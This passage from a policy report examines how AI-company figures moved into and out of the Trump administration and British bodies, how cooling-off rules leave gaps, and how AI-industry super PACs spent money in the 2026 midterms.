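*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy in industry's favor. But AI companies disagree about much of that policy, and Craft's remaining holdings were mostly in software companies, which are more likely to buy access to frontier models than to train them.

| Issue | Sacks | Craft's probable interest | OpenAI | Anthropic |
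|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Override them | Fewer rules for start-ups | Override them | Opposed a moratorium; wanted a national standard |
| AI chip exports | Loosen controls | Indirect gain if the industry grows | Keep tiers, with more countries in the freest | Tighter controls on China |
| Federal oversight of models | Voluntary and quick | Cheap models from many suppliers | Licensing in 2023; voluntary testing by 2025 | Some binding duties |

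Sacks's opposition to state AI laws matches both his firm's interest and OpenAI's. According to Michigan Public, he pressed his position inside the White House several times without success before Trump signed the December 2025 order against such laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it alongside OpenAI and Google. The repeated refusals suggest that Sacks could not get the order simply by asking, and that his persistence made some difference.

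Sacks's firm had much less to gain directly from his work on chips. Sacks and Huang had not met before 2025 but soon became close, and in the White House Sacks repeated Huang's case against export bans. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates, which alarmed colleagues who feared that China would get access to them. In July he helped Huang make the case to Trump for resuming sales to China. Hoffman said that Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people, and that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal.

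If she is right about the holdings, this episode looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture than a disguised bribe, and a stricter waiver would not have prevented it. Evidence of what Sacks thought about chip exports before he met Huang would help settle the question. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who lobbied against Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a bigger problem than his conflicts of interest.

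Sacks has accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The charge had some basis against OpenAI, because Sam Altman proposed licensing AI models in 2023, and less against Anthropic, whose preferred laws exempt small developers. Even if he was right about OpenAI, Sacks also had a financial reason to oppose licences, since they could leave the start-ups Craft invests in with fewer suppliers and higher prices.

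After the Times article, Altman wrote of Sacks, "I am grateful we have him", according to a profile carried by LexisNexis. Sacks did not always side with the large labs. In November 2025 he wrote that if a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic failed, others would take its place, and that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Weeks later he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession. In June 2026, when Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, Fortune reported that Sacks had warned against nationalisation.

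Other officials also restrained him. He planned to have All-In host the July 2025 event where Trump presented the AI Action Plan, and the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for benefits that included access to a private reception. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a co-host because she did not want the administration to appear to endorse the podcast. Hoffman said that All-In lost money on the event and that the reception never took place.

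### Other investors and executives

Two officials came from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI and also finances election campaigns. Sriram Krishnan, who had been a general partner there, was the senior White House adviser on AI policy from January 2025 to the end of June 2026 and worked closely with Sacks. His former firm got much of what it wanted from the White House on state laws, but the result might well have been the same without him because Sacks and Trump both supported the firm's position.

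Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, in July 2025. This is not an AI post, but it affects who works on AI in government. In December his office announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir signed up as partners and agreed to consider the recruits for jobs afterwards. The government badly needs these skills, but the programme also comes close to the arrangement that is hardest to police in Laffont and Tirole's model, a legal offer of a later job. This is much less of a concern for a recruit who repairs a benefits website than for one who advises on buying AI models.

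Michael Kratsios was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term and later a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of the White House science office, which had collected the comments on the AI Action Plan. Three months later, Axios reported that Meta had agreed to pay about $15 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. Any official who still held Scale shares that June would have gained a great deal, so the date on which a former executive sells shares matters more than the promise to sell them. Kratsios's return to government is weak evidence of capture by Scale, because he had worked on technology policy for Trump before he joined the company.

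Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and start-up investor, became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in May 2025 and soon oversaw its AI office as well. He was the Pentagon's main negotiator with Anthropic in the dispute that led the administration to bar the company from military work. The case shows that an official with a business background can still be harsh with a company. Because harsh treatment of one lab can also help its competitors, the case does not settle whose interests Michael served.

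On 13 June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and by then an adviser to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army on technology while keeping their jobs.

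Three days later the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. The commissions probably do not explain the contract, because officials do not normally negotiate such contracts in three days, and Anthropic, Google and xAI, none of which had an executive in the unit, received contracts with the same ceiling in July. The longer-term worry is that an executive who advises the Army on what technology it needs can learn what it is likely to buy. Section 208 bars the four from official work on particular matters affecting their employers, but it does not prevent them from learning about the Army's plans through their other work.

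### Who tests the models

Governments also recruit from AI companies for technical work. The US government founded its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House economic staff. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended before founding a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Of the seven leaders the institute had by April 2024, only he had worked on models at a frontier lab.

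Britain recruited more heavily from the labs. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as chief scientist. Irving had earlier worked at OpenAI, as had Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer. Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, had worked at Google DeepMind.

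Britain gave its taskforce an initial £100 million, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The British institute has advertised research posts paying up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. Most US federal salaries are capped below $200,000. Frontier labs often pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares.

Those shares cause a legal problem whatever the owner's motives. An American official who owns part of a lab cannot lawfully help to test its models without a waiver, and shares in a private company can be difficult to sell. A researcher who has spent five years at a start-up may have nearly all their savings in its shares. That researcher would struggle to pass the test that Sacks passed, even though a government that wants to understand frontier models needs the researcher more.

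Neither institute has a general legal power to make a company submit a model for testing. In August 2024, the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. An institute that relies on a lab's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing the lab, whether or not any of the institute's staff used to work there.

### Whether governments can do without them

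The usual defence of these appointments is that officials cannot oversee what they do not understand. If the government refuses to hire anybody with industry experience, or demands sacrifices so large that nobody takes the job, its officials will depend even more on what the companies tell them. On this view, a waiver is worth granting to hire someone who can tell when a company is wrong.

The British institute's findings are a strong argument for appointing people like Irving and Christiano, because it is hard to see how staff with no experience of frontier models could have produced them. In May 2024 the institute reported that users could get past the safeguards of every model it had tested by using basic techniques, which the labs would not have chosen to advertise. In the terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, the supervisor learned something damaging and told the public, although the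 institute did not name the models.

The argument is much weaker for Sacks. His experience was in founding and financing start-ups, which helps an official predict how a rule will affect investment but not judge whether a model is dangerous. The government could have had his advice without giving him a leading role in decisions about industries in which he still held hundreds of stakes. It could also have required him to sell more of them, though he might have refused the job. Trump might then have chosen another adviser with similar views. The policies might not have changed much, but the public would have had less reason to doubt the adviser's motives.

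Oversight also requires expertise from outside the labs. Universities, the intelligence services and independent testing groups train people who can evaluate models, and Kelly ran the American institute without having worked at a lab. Former lab employees know things that outsiders would take months to learn, such as which internal tests a company probably ran and what it could have left out of a report. But they can use that knowledge only if the company has to hand over the model and answer their questions, and hiring more of them does not give either institute the power to require this.

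## Officials who left government for the companies

Companies also hire people who have just left government. The most disputed hire of 2026 was Dean Ball, the policy writer behind the 2025 framework for private certification, who advised the White House on AI from April to August 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that he would lead a new policy team. Within two weeks of his first day, a senior Pentagon official had publicly called him the AI world's village idiot, so his hiring is a weak example of a company recruiting a former official for his friends in government.

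### Ball's months in the White House

Ball came to government from think tanks rather than industry. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile, lists fellowships at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and at the America First Policy Institute, which Trump allies founded. He had also advised Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigned for California's SB 813. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was leading work on the AI Action Plan. The office cannot give agencies orders. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from soon after he left, Ball estimated that the office had only 25 or 30 staff at his departure.

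Ball says that he "held the pen" for most of the process. This gave him real power, because agencies' comments on a draft often conflict and whoever keeps the document decides between them. He also chose to send each agency only the passages that concerned it, which produced between 20 and 40 separate negotiations. Other White House offices saw the whole text about a month before publication, but the agencies saw it only at the last minute, so few people outside the White House could object to the plan as a whole.

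Accounts differ on how much Ball contributed to the plan. The Revolving Door Project calls him its primary author, while *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), from his own think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, credits him with "co-authorship". In the summer of 2026, three White House officials told the New York Post that Ball had exaggerated his role. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his colleagues regularly ignored, according to SmarterX, an AI education company that summarised the Post's report.

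Neither account is neutral, since the officials spoke anonymously during a quarrel with Ball, and Ball has an interest in claiming much of the credit. The accounts are also more compatible than they seem, because Ball could have written most of the text while the president and his senior advisers set its direction. Trump's January 2025 order had largely set that direction before Ball arrived. Ball says the draft was about three-quarters the same as the published plan by late April. He had been in the job for a few weeks at most, so he must have worked very fast or built on colleagues' work. He says he did most of the research before he joined.

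Ball's views before he took the post matter more to the question of capture than exactly how much of the plan he wrote. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, as did OpenAI, and he favoured light regulation well before either the White House or OpenAI employed him. The plan gave OpenAI less than it wanted on state laws, and OpenAI announced his appointment ten months after he left government. None of this suggests that he wrote the plan to please a future employer.

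Ball left because he thought the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas. Before OpenAI hired him, he also said publicly that carrying out the plan required people who had established trust with the agencies, and that working with the bureaucracy was not his strength.

### From critic to employee

After leaving government, Ball returned to his newsletter and criticised the administration increasingly sharply. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, he called the decision "a psychotic power grab" and probably illegal. He was defending OpenAI's closest rival four months before he announced his new job at OpenAI. In June he warned against moving the oversight of AI models into intelligence agencies, where the work would be classified. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports his claim that about 15 people were improvising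 the government's AI policy.

On 26 June, between announcing the move and starting the job, Ball published an essay with 35 recommendations. He argued that Trump's order on voluntary reviews of new models had in effect made approval compulsory before release. That argument would suit any lab that wants to release models without waiting for officials, including OpenAI. Ball also wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, suspects that this remark angered officials most.

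The open quarrel began in July over Chinese models. Ball posted that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around their use. Banks and hospitals would probably avoid Chinese models if officials merely hinted that using them might cause trouble with regulators, and American labs would gain customers without Congress passing a law. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture. Ball replied that he had not meant it as a good idea. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, then made the village idiot remark, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). White House officials also warned, through the New York Post, that OpenAI had put its relationship with the government at risk by hiring Ball.

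OpenAI responded that Ball's role was research, not lobbying. Roetzer doubted that the arrangement would last, but Ball was still at OpenAI months later. In August he launched his team's blog, noting that its posts would not represent the company's positions (Ball, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, 2026). In October he gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its site in November.

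### What OpenAI could get from him

Ball can do little for OpenAI with the officials who attacked him, but he has other ties to the government through his think tank, where he remains a fellow. The Revolving Door Project lists former affiliates of the think tank in the National Security Council, the State Department and the government's AI testing centre, and Ball's former boss, Michael Kratsios, once sat on its board. These people may not share those officials' opinion of Ball. However, Ball had joined the think tank as a policy writer, so OpenAI might have obtained the same ties by hiring someone who had never worked in the White House.

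Ball's ideas are probably more useful to the company than his contacts. In *That Untravell'd World*, his announcement of the move, Ball (2026) wrote that the team would work on catastrophic risk, AI's effect on jobs and relations between labs and governments, and that it would propose legislation as well as advise on the company's internal rules. He had already drafted a model statute. A congressional aide or a state legislator can use a good draft whatever Sacks thinks of its author, so hostility in one part of the government does not stop this kind of help, which Hall and Deardorff described as a legislative subsidy.

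Ball's reputation for independence is also useful to OpenAI, because readers may trust him more than a spokesman. He said that, with some exceptions, he would not need OpenAI's approval for what he writes in his newsletter, on X or in a forthcoming book, and that he would not have taken the job otherwise. He also expected few sharp disagreements with the company's leaders, because he believed that they shared many of his objectives. It will be harder for readers to tell whether he would have held a view that suits OpenAI anyway, but they can compare it with the newsletter posts he wrote before OpenAI was paying him.

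### Three ways a job could matter

Officials might go easy on a company that could hire them later, and those it hires might use their government contacts on its behalf. Or the company might simply hire people who already share its views. Officials who hope to work in the field might also drift towards the views of its main employers.

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared examiners' decisions on applications from their future employers with their decisions on other applications. Examiners granted between roughly a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might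 have hired them. It was strongest in years when firms had more vacancies, which friendship or shared opinions would not explain. The agency also issued patents that attracted fewer citations, a rough sign of lower quality.

Other research points the opposite way. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tracked 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients in such cases had generally been tougher. Their cases recovered a larger share of the losses and more often named the chief executive as a defendant. One explanation is that law firms want skilled lawyers, and winning cases demonstrates skill. The study did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

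A study of bank regulators also fits the idea that employers pay for skill. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Banks seem to value knowledge of the rules most when enforcement is strict. If they were mainly rewarding lenient regulators, one would not expect them to make the most job offers in strict periods.

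The standard study of the value of lobbyists' contacts is *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen. It examined lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists lost the connection but kept their knowledge of policy and procedure. The revenue they brought in fell immediately by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year, and stayed lower. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, found that when a member of Congress moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that member tended to start working on the new committee's subjects.

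These studies measure what clients pay for, not whether clients get the policy they want, but they are still relevant to Ball's case. When he quarrelled with his former colleagues, he lost much of what a lobbyist loses when a senator retires. The lobbyists in the study kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which suggests that clients were paying for more than the connection to the senator, although some of the revenue they kept came from other connections.

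Shared outlook is the hardest of the three to measure, because officials may feel pressure even if no one offers them a job. If most well-paid jobs in AI policy are at a few labs and the groups they fund, an ambitious official can guess which opinions will make it harder to get hired.

No published study appears to have measured any of these effects in AI policy. Researchers can compare the hundreds of similar decisions an examiner makes, but an AI adviser may work on one plan and two executive orders. Most moves to the labs also happened only in the past few years. For now, the four questions about individual decisions are a better guide than statistics.

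### Who else has moved

The table lists some of the better-known moves. Not all of these people were regulators, and several had left office years earlier.

| Person | Public post | Company post | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Clegg | UK deputy prime minister, 2010–15 | Head of global affairs, Facebook (now Meta), until 2025 | 2018 |
| Sasha Baker | US Defense Department and National Security Council under Biden | National security policy, OpenAI | 2024 |
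| Katrina Mulligan | US Defense Department under Biden | National security partnerships, OpenAI | 2024 |
| Tarun Chhabra | US National Security Council under Biden | National security policy, Anthropic | 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, 2022–24 | Senior adviser, Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor, 2010–16 | Head of OpenAI for Countries | December 2025 |
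| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Board of directors, Anthropic | February 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-leader of a 2025 study that informed California's SB 53 | Chief global affairs officer, Anthropic | August 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | Director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | September 2026 |

The longest list is Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which included 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry as of 3 August 2026. The group's follow-up, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), lists 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir.

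The project searched for former officials at AI companies, so its total cannot show whether AI attracts more of them than banking or law. A president makes about 4,000 political appointments, and nearly all of the appointees need new jobs when the other party wins. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may also have pushed out officials who had planned to stay. It also defines AI companies broadly, including consultancies and venture capital firms.

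The hires suggest what kind of experience the labs want. OpenAI hired Baker and Mulligan from national security posts. It also hired two people from the Commerce Department office that awarded subsidies to chip makers, including Morgan Dwyer, who had overseen the building of a $39 billion investment portfolio. Such people know how the Pentagon buys things and what officials look for in a large industrial project, which is useful even when they have no friends in the current administration.

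Hiring former officials can also create political problems. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several former Biden staffers in early 2025. OpenAI drew similar complaints from conservatives when it hired Ann O'Leary, who had worked for Gavin Newsom and Hillary Clinton, to lead its global policy work, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The companies may have made these hires with a later administration in mind. The Revolving Door Project worries that a future Democratic president will bring the same people back to write AI policy.

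Anthropic has since recruited Republicans too. Besides Liddell, it has used Harrison Fields, a deputy press secretary in Trump's White House until August 2025, as a consultant. Fields told a reporter that he was not on the staff and did not lobby for the company, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. Neither connection prevented the administration from barring Anthropic from Pentagon work in the same month that Liddell joined its board.

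Cuéllar's move comes closest to the pattern that worries critics. He co-led the study that informed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. In January 2026 he joined the trust that is meant to hold Anthropic to its public purpose, and in August the company made him its first global affairs chief, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Shared views explain this sequence better than a reward for a favorable report does. Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and then led a large foreign policy think tank, so he hardly needed to slant a report to find work. The bill that followed his study also required more of Anthropic.

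Sunak's record is also mixed. As prime minister he created the institute that now tests frontier models, including Anthropic's, and argued against rushing to regulate AI. Both were public knowledge long before Anthropic hired him, and he said he would give his pay to charity. Osborne had left the Treasury more than nine years before OpenAI hired him, so it is not plausible that the prospect of the job made him lenient in office. He knows ministers in many countries, which is useful in a job selling national AI partnerships to governments.

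### What the cooling-off rules leave open

The main US law on the subject, section 207 of the criminal code, mostly restricts whom former officials may contact and seldom restricts which jobs they may take. It permanently bars them from contacting the federal government on someone else's behalf about a specific case, such as a contract or an investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government.

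A broader rule applies to senior officials, a group that in 2025 covered most people with a basic salary above about $195,000. For one year after leaving, they may not contact their former department on behalf of anyone else to seek official action, even on matters they never handled. For cabinet secretaries and others of that rank, the ban lasts two years and also covers contact with top officials across the executive branch.

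These rules have large gaps. The permanent ban covers cases with specific parties, so it does not reach general policy like the AI Action Plan. The one-year ban would have applied to Ball only if his salary was high enough, and would have expired in August 2026, weeks after he started at OpenAI. Former executive branch officials can usually lobby Congress immediately. They can also help from behind the scenes, by telling colleagues whom to call, which argument will work and how to word a letter, as long as they do not make the contact themselves. The law does restrict such help in some trade negotiations and in work for foreign governments.

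Presidents have sometimes imposed stricter limits. President Biden required his appointees to sign a pledge that extended the one-year ban to two years. It also barred senior appointees, for one year, from helping others behind the scenes to make lobbying contacts that they could not make themselves. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. He had imposed a five-year lobbying ban on his own appointees in 2017 and cancelled it hours before he left office in 2021.

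Another federal law comes closer to banning officials from taking company jobs. Those who played a leading part in awarding or managing a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor for a year. This could matter for AI, since the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four labs had far higher ceilings. But the law covers contracting officers and programme managers, not the advisers who decide the government's AI policy.

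Federal cooling-off rules also do not cover most people who leave state governments, where much of American AI law now originates. In September 2026 OpenAI hired several people to work on state policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), they included Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House before moving to Meta, and Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official who had most recently worked for Amazon and whose father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate Democrats. Cooling-off rules do not limit family connections, and any limit that does apply will usually expire while a former official works for another company.

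Britain relied on an advisory committee that could recommend conditions but not enforce them. It advised Sunak not to lobby the government for Anthropic until two years after he left office. The government abolished the committee the same month his appointment became public and divided its work between two other bodies.

Longer bans on former officials contacting the government would limit the kind of influence that the Senate study measured, but they would also make government service less attractive to experts whom it already struggles to recruit. They would do less to stop officials from being lenient toward a possible future employer, because the company can wait for a ban to end, and they would do nothing about an outlook that officials and companies share. They would also have made little difference to Ball, who reaches officials mainly by publishing.

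## Super PACs in the 2026 congressional elections

Companies can also try to influence who holds office. US law bars them from giving money to candidates for Congress, and it limits an individual to a few thousand dollars per candidate in each election. Both can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs with money from the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars, partly against each other. Leading the Future wanted light regulation, and its main donors included OpenAI's president. Public First wanted stricter rules, and much of its money came from Anthropic.

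### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors built up for the 2024 elections. The Argument describes a simple strategy in which politicians who opposed crypto would face hostile advertisements or see the money go to an opponent. Fairshake also advertised for friendly candidates in both parties. It spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of the industry, who lost his seat. The following year Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that Sacks promoted, with votes from both parties. Many members had other reasons to support it, including the president's backing.

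Super PAC attacks work best at deterring criticism on subjects that few voters care about. A candidate who criticises crypto gains almost no votes and risks facing millions of dollars in attack spending, so saying nothing is safer. If voters already dislike the industry, the candidate can make the attacks a campaign issue.

### Who gives, and who has to say so

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements. The network supports a single national AI framework that would override state laws.

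Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). By 14 October 2026, Leading the Future's main committee had reported $75.98 million in receipts, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to a Fortune review of the filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). HR NEWS (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. If these figures are right, four people supplied nearly all of the committee's money.

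The network had claimed a much larger sum, more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges that never arrived, and some may be money held by Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

Public First centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. The nonprofit is tied to three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. It does not have to name its donors, and when it gives money to a super PAC, the filing shows only the nonprofit's name. It gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed Alex Bores, a New York candidate, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

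Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026 and a second $20 million gift in July. Together they probably made up no more than two-fifths of the group's funding. Scripps News reported in September that Anthropic had supplied half of the group's $80 million, but the group had announced that total on 30 June, three weeks before the second gift. The other donors are mostly unknown. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

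A company's gift uses company money and usually reflects company policy, while an executive's gift is a personal decision. OpenAI can therefore say that Brockman's donations are his own affair. But he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after heavy protest from OpenAI employees, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. This condition may limit election spending less than it seems to. In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit has $40 million from a company for public education only and $60 million from other donors. If it would have spent $40 million on education anyway, the condition changes nothing, because the company's money replaces other money that can now go to elections. The condition does restrict the nonprofit if it would otherwise have spent less than $40 million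 on education. Tax law also bars a nonprofit of this type from making elections its main activity, so the more it spends on education, the more it may legally spend on campaigns.

Voters also have trouble finding out who makes the advertisements. In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware corporations (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October, the payments exceeded $30 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept, 2026).

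### The New York primary

Leading the Future's first target was Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent a little over $8 million against him. One of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future.

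Public First and its allies spent more to help Bores, but published totals differ. HR NEWS relays a figure of $13.2 million for the Public First network, based on FEC filings, and Bloomberg gives $15 million. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million because it includes other super PACs that favour AI safety. For the same reason, Fortune's total for both sides' spending on the race is $27 million, while The Intercept's is $21.3 million.

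On 23 June Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 35 per cent to 39.1 per cent with most of the vote counted. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money may not have been the cause. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. The pro-Bores groups also outspent Think Big by at least three to two. Some observers told The Intercept that the attacks helped Bores because he could run as the AI industry's enemy. The effect of the spending cannot be established in a crowded race decided by about four points.

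The industry did not gain a friendly vote in Congress either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either.

The super PACs probably meant their spending on the race to influence other politicians as well. Before the vote, Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' election spending, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Bores described a similar motive in his concession speech, saying that the "AI oligarchs" had set out to make people afraid to stand up to them and had failed (WYSU, 2026).

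The attacks did help their opponents raise money. Public First Action said it took in $20 million in the ten days to 30 June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Two Democratic operatives founded another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future. By mid-October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, had said he would not give again. That same month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

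### The general election

After the summer, both networks largely withdrew from close races. By 26 October, Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, only 31 per cent of it on races that analysts considered competitive, and still had $34 million. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

American Mission's largest gamble was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. It and Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to it, spent $4.8 million to defend the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, both of whom lost.

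Leading the Future still had the higher win rate. Of the 48 candidates it backed, 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. But these numbers mostly reflect which seats each network chose. More than 90 per cent of House incumbents win re-election in a typical year, so a super PAC can win most of its races by backing incumbents in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) counted AI and crypto super PACs together and found that their candidates won all the safe races, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

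The national swing to the Democrats also makes it hard to tell how much either network affected the results. Most Republicans the two networks supported in close races lost, including some Public First had backed for favouring AI safety. The Democrats who won with Public First's help included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI Act, but they ran in a good year for their party. AI probably did matter to the results. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, though these voters may still have chosen mainly by party.

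### Why the totals differ

News organisations published very different totals for the same campaign. The table gives the main ones in millions of dollars.

| What the figure counts | Up to | Leading the Future | Public First | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on 40 candidates | End of June | – | – | at least 44 |
| All congressional primaries | October | 27.4 | about 23 | 50.7 |
| General election | 26 October | 7.4 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
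| Payments by the main committee | 14 October | 52.2 | – | – |
| The campaign as a whole | Early November | at least 54 | over 63 | at least 117 |

The June figure comes from CNBC (2026), and the combined primary total and the general election figures come from The Intercept. Leading the Future's primary spending comes from TechCrunch, as summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Subtracting it from the combined primary total leaves about $23 million for Public First. The main committee's payments come from its FEC filing, and the totals in the last row come from Bloomberg.

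According to the October filing, the main committee paid out $52.2 million, of which $47 million went to other committees that then spent it on advertisements. Adding these transfers to the advertising spending counts the same money twice. Bloomberg's figure of $54 million is close to the $52.2 million in the filing, so it may describe money that left the main committee rather than money spent on candidates.

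The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself and is more than twice the candidate spending shown in the filings. The rest may include policy advertisements, staff and grants to other groups, such as the $3 million the network gave to a committee supporting Wiener. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), but it had spent very little on general election races by late October. Advertisements that praise a member's record without asking for a vote may not appear in the filings as election spending.

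White's tracker puts all AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate candidates at $79 million across 68 seats. This is the safest total to quote because it is based on filings and includes the smaller groups. The sums for South Carolina differ because they cover different groups. WIRED reported over $2 million from American Mission alone, while the $4.8 million also includes Building the Future.

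The donors' own totals are larger still because they also gave to many other causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico article by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the campaign, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million. Fairshake spent $166 million, about twice as much as all the AI super PACs combined.

### What donations buy

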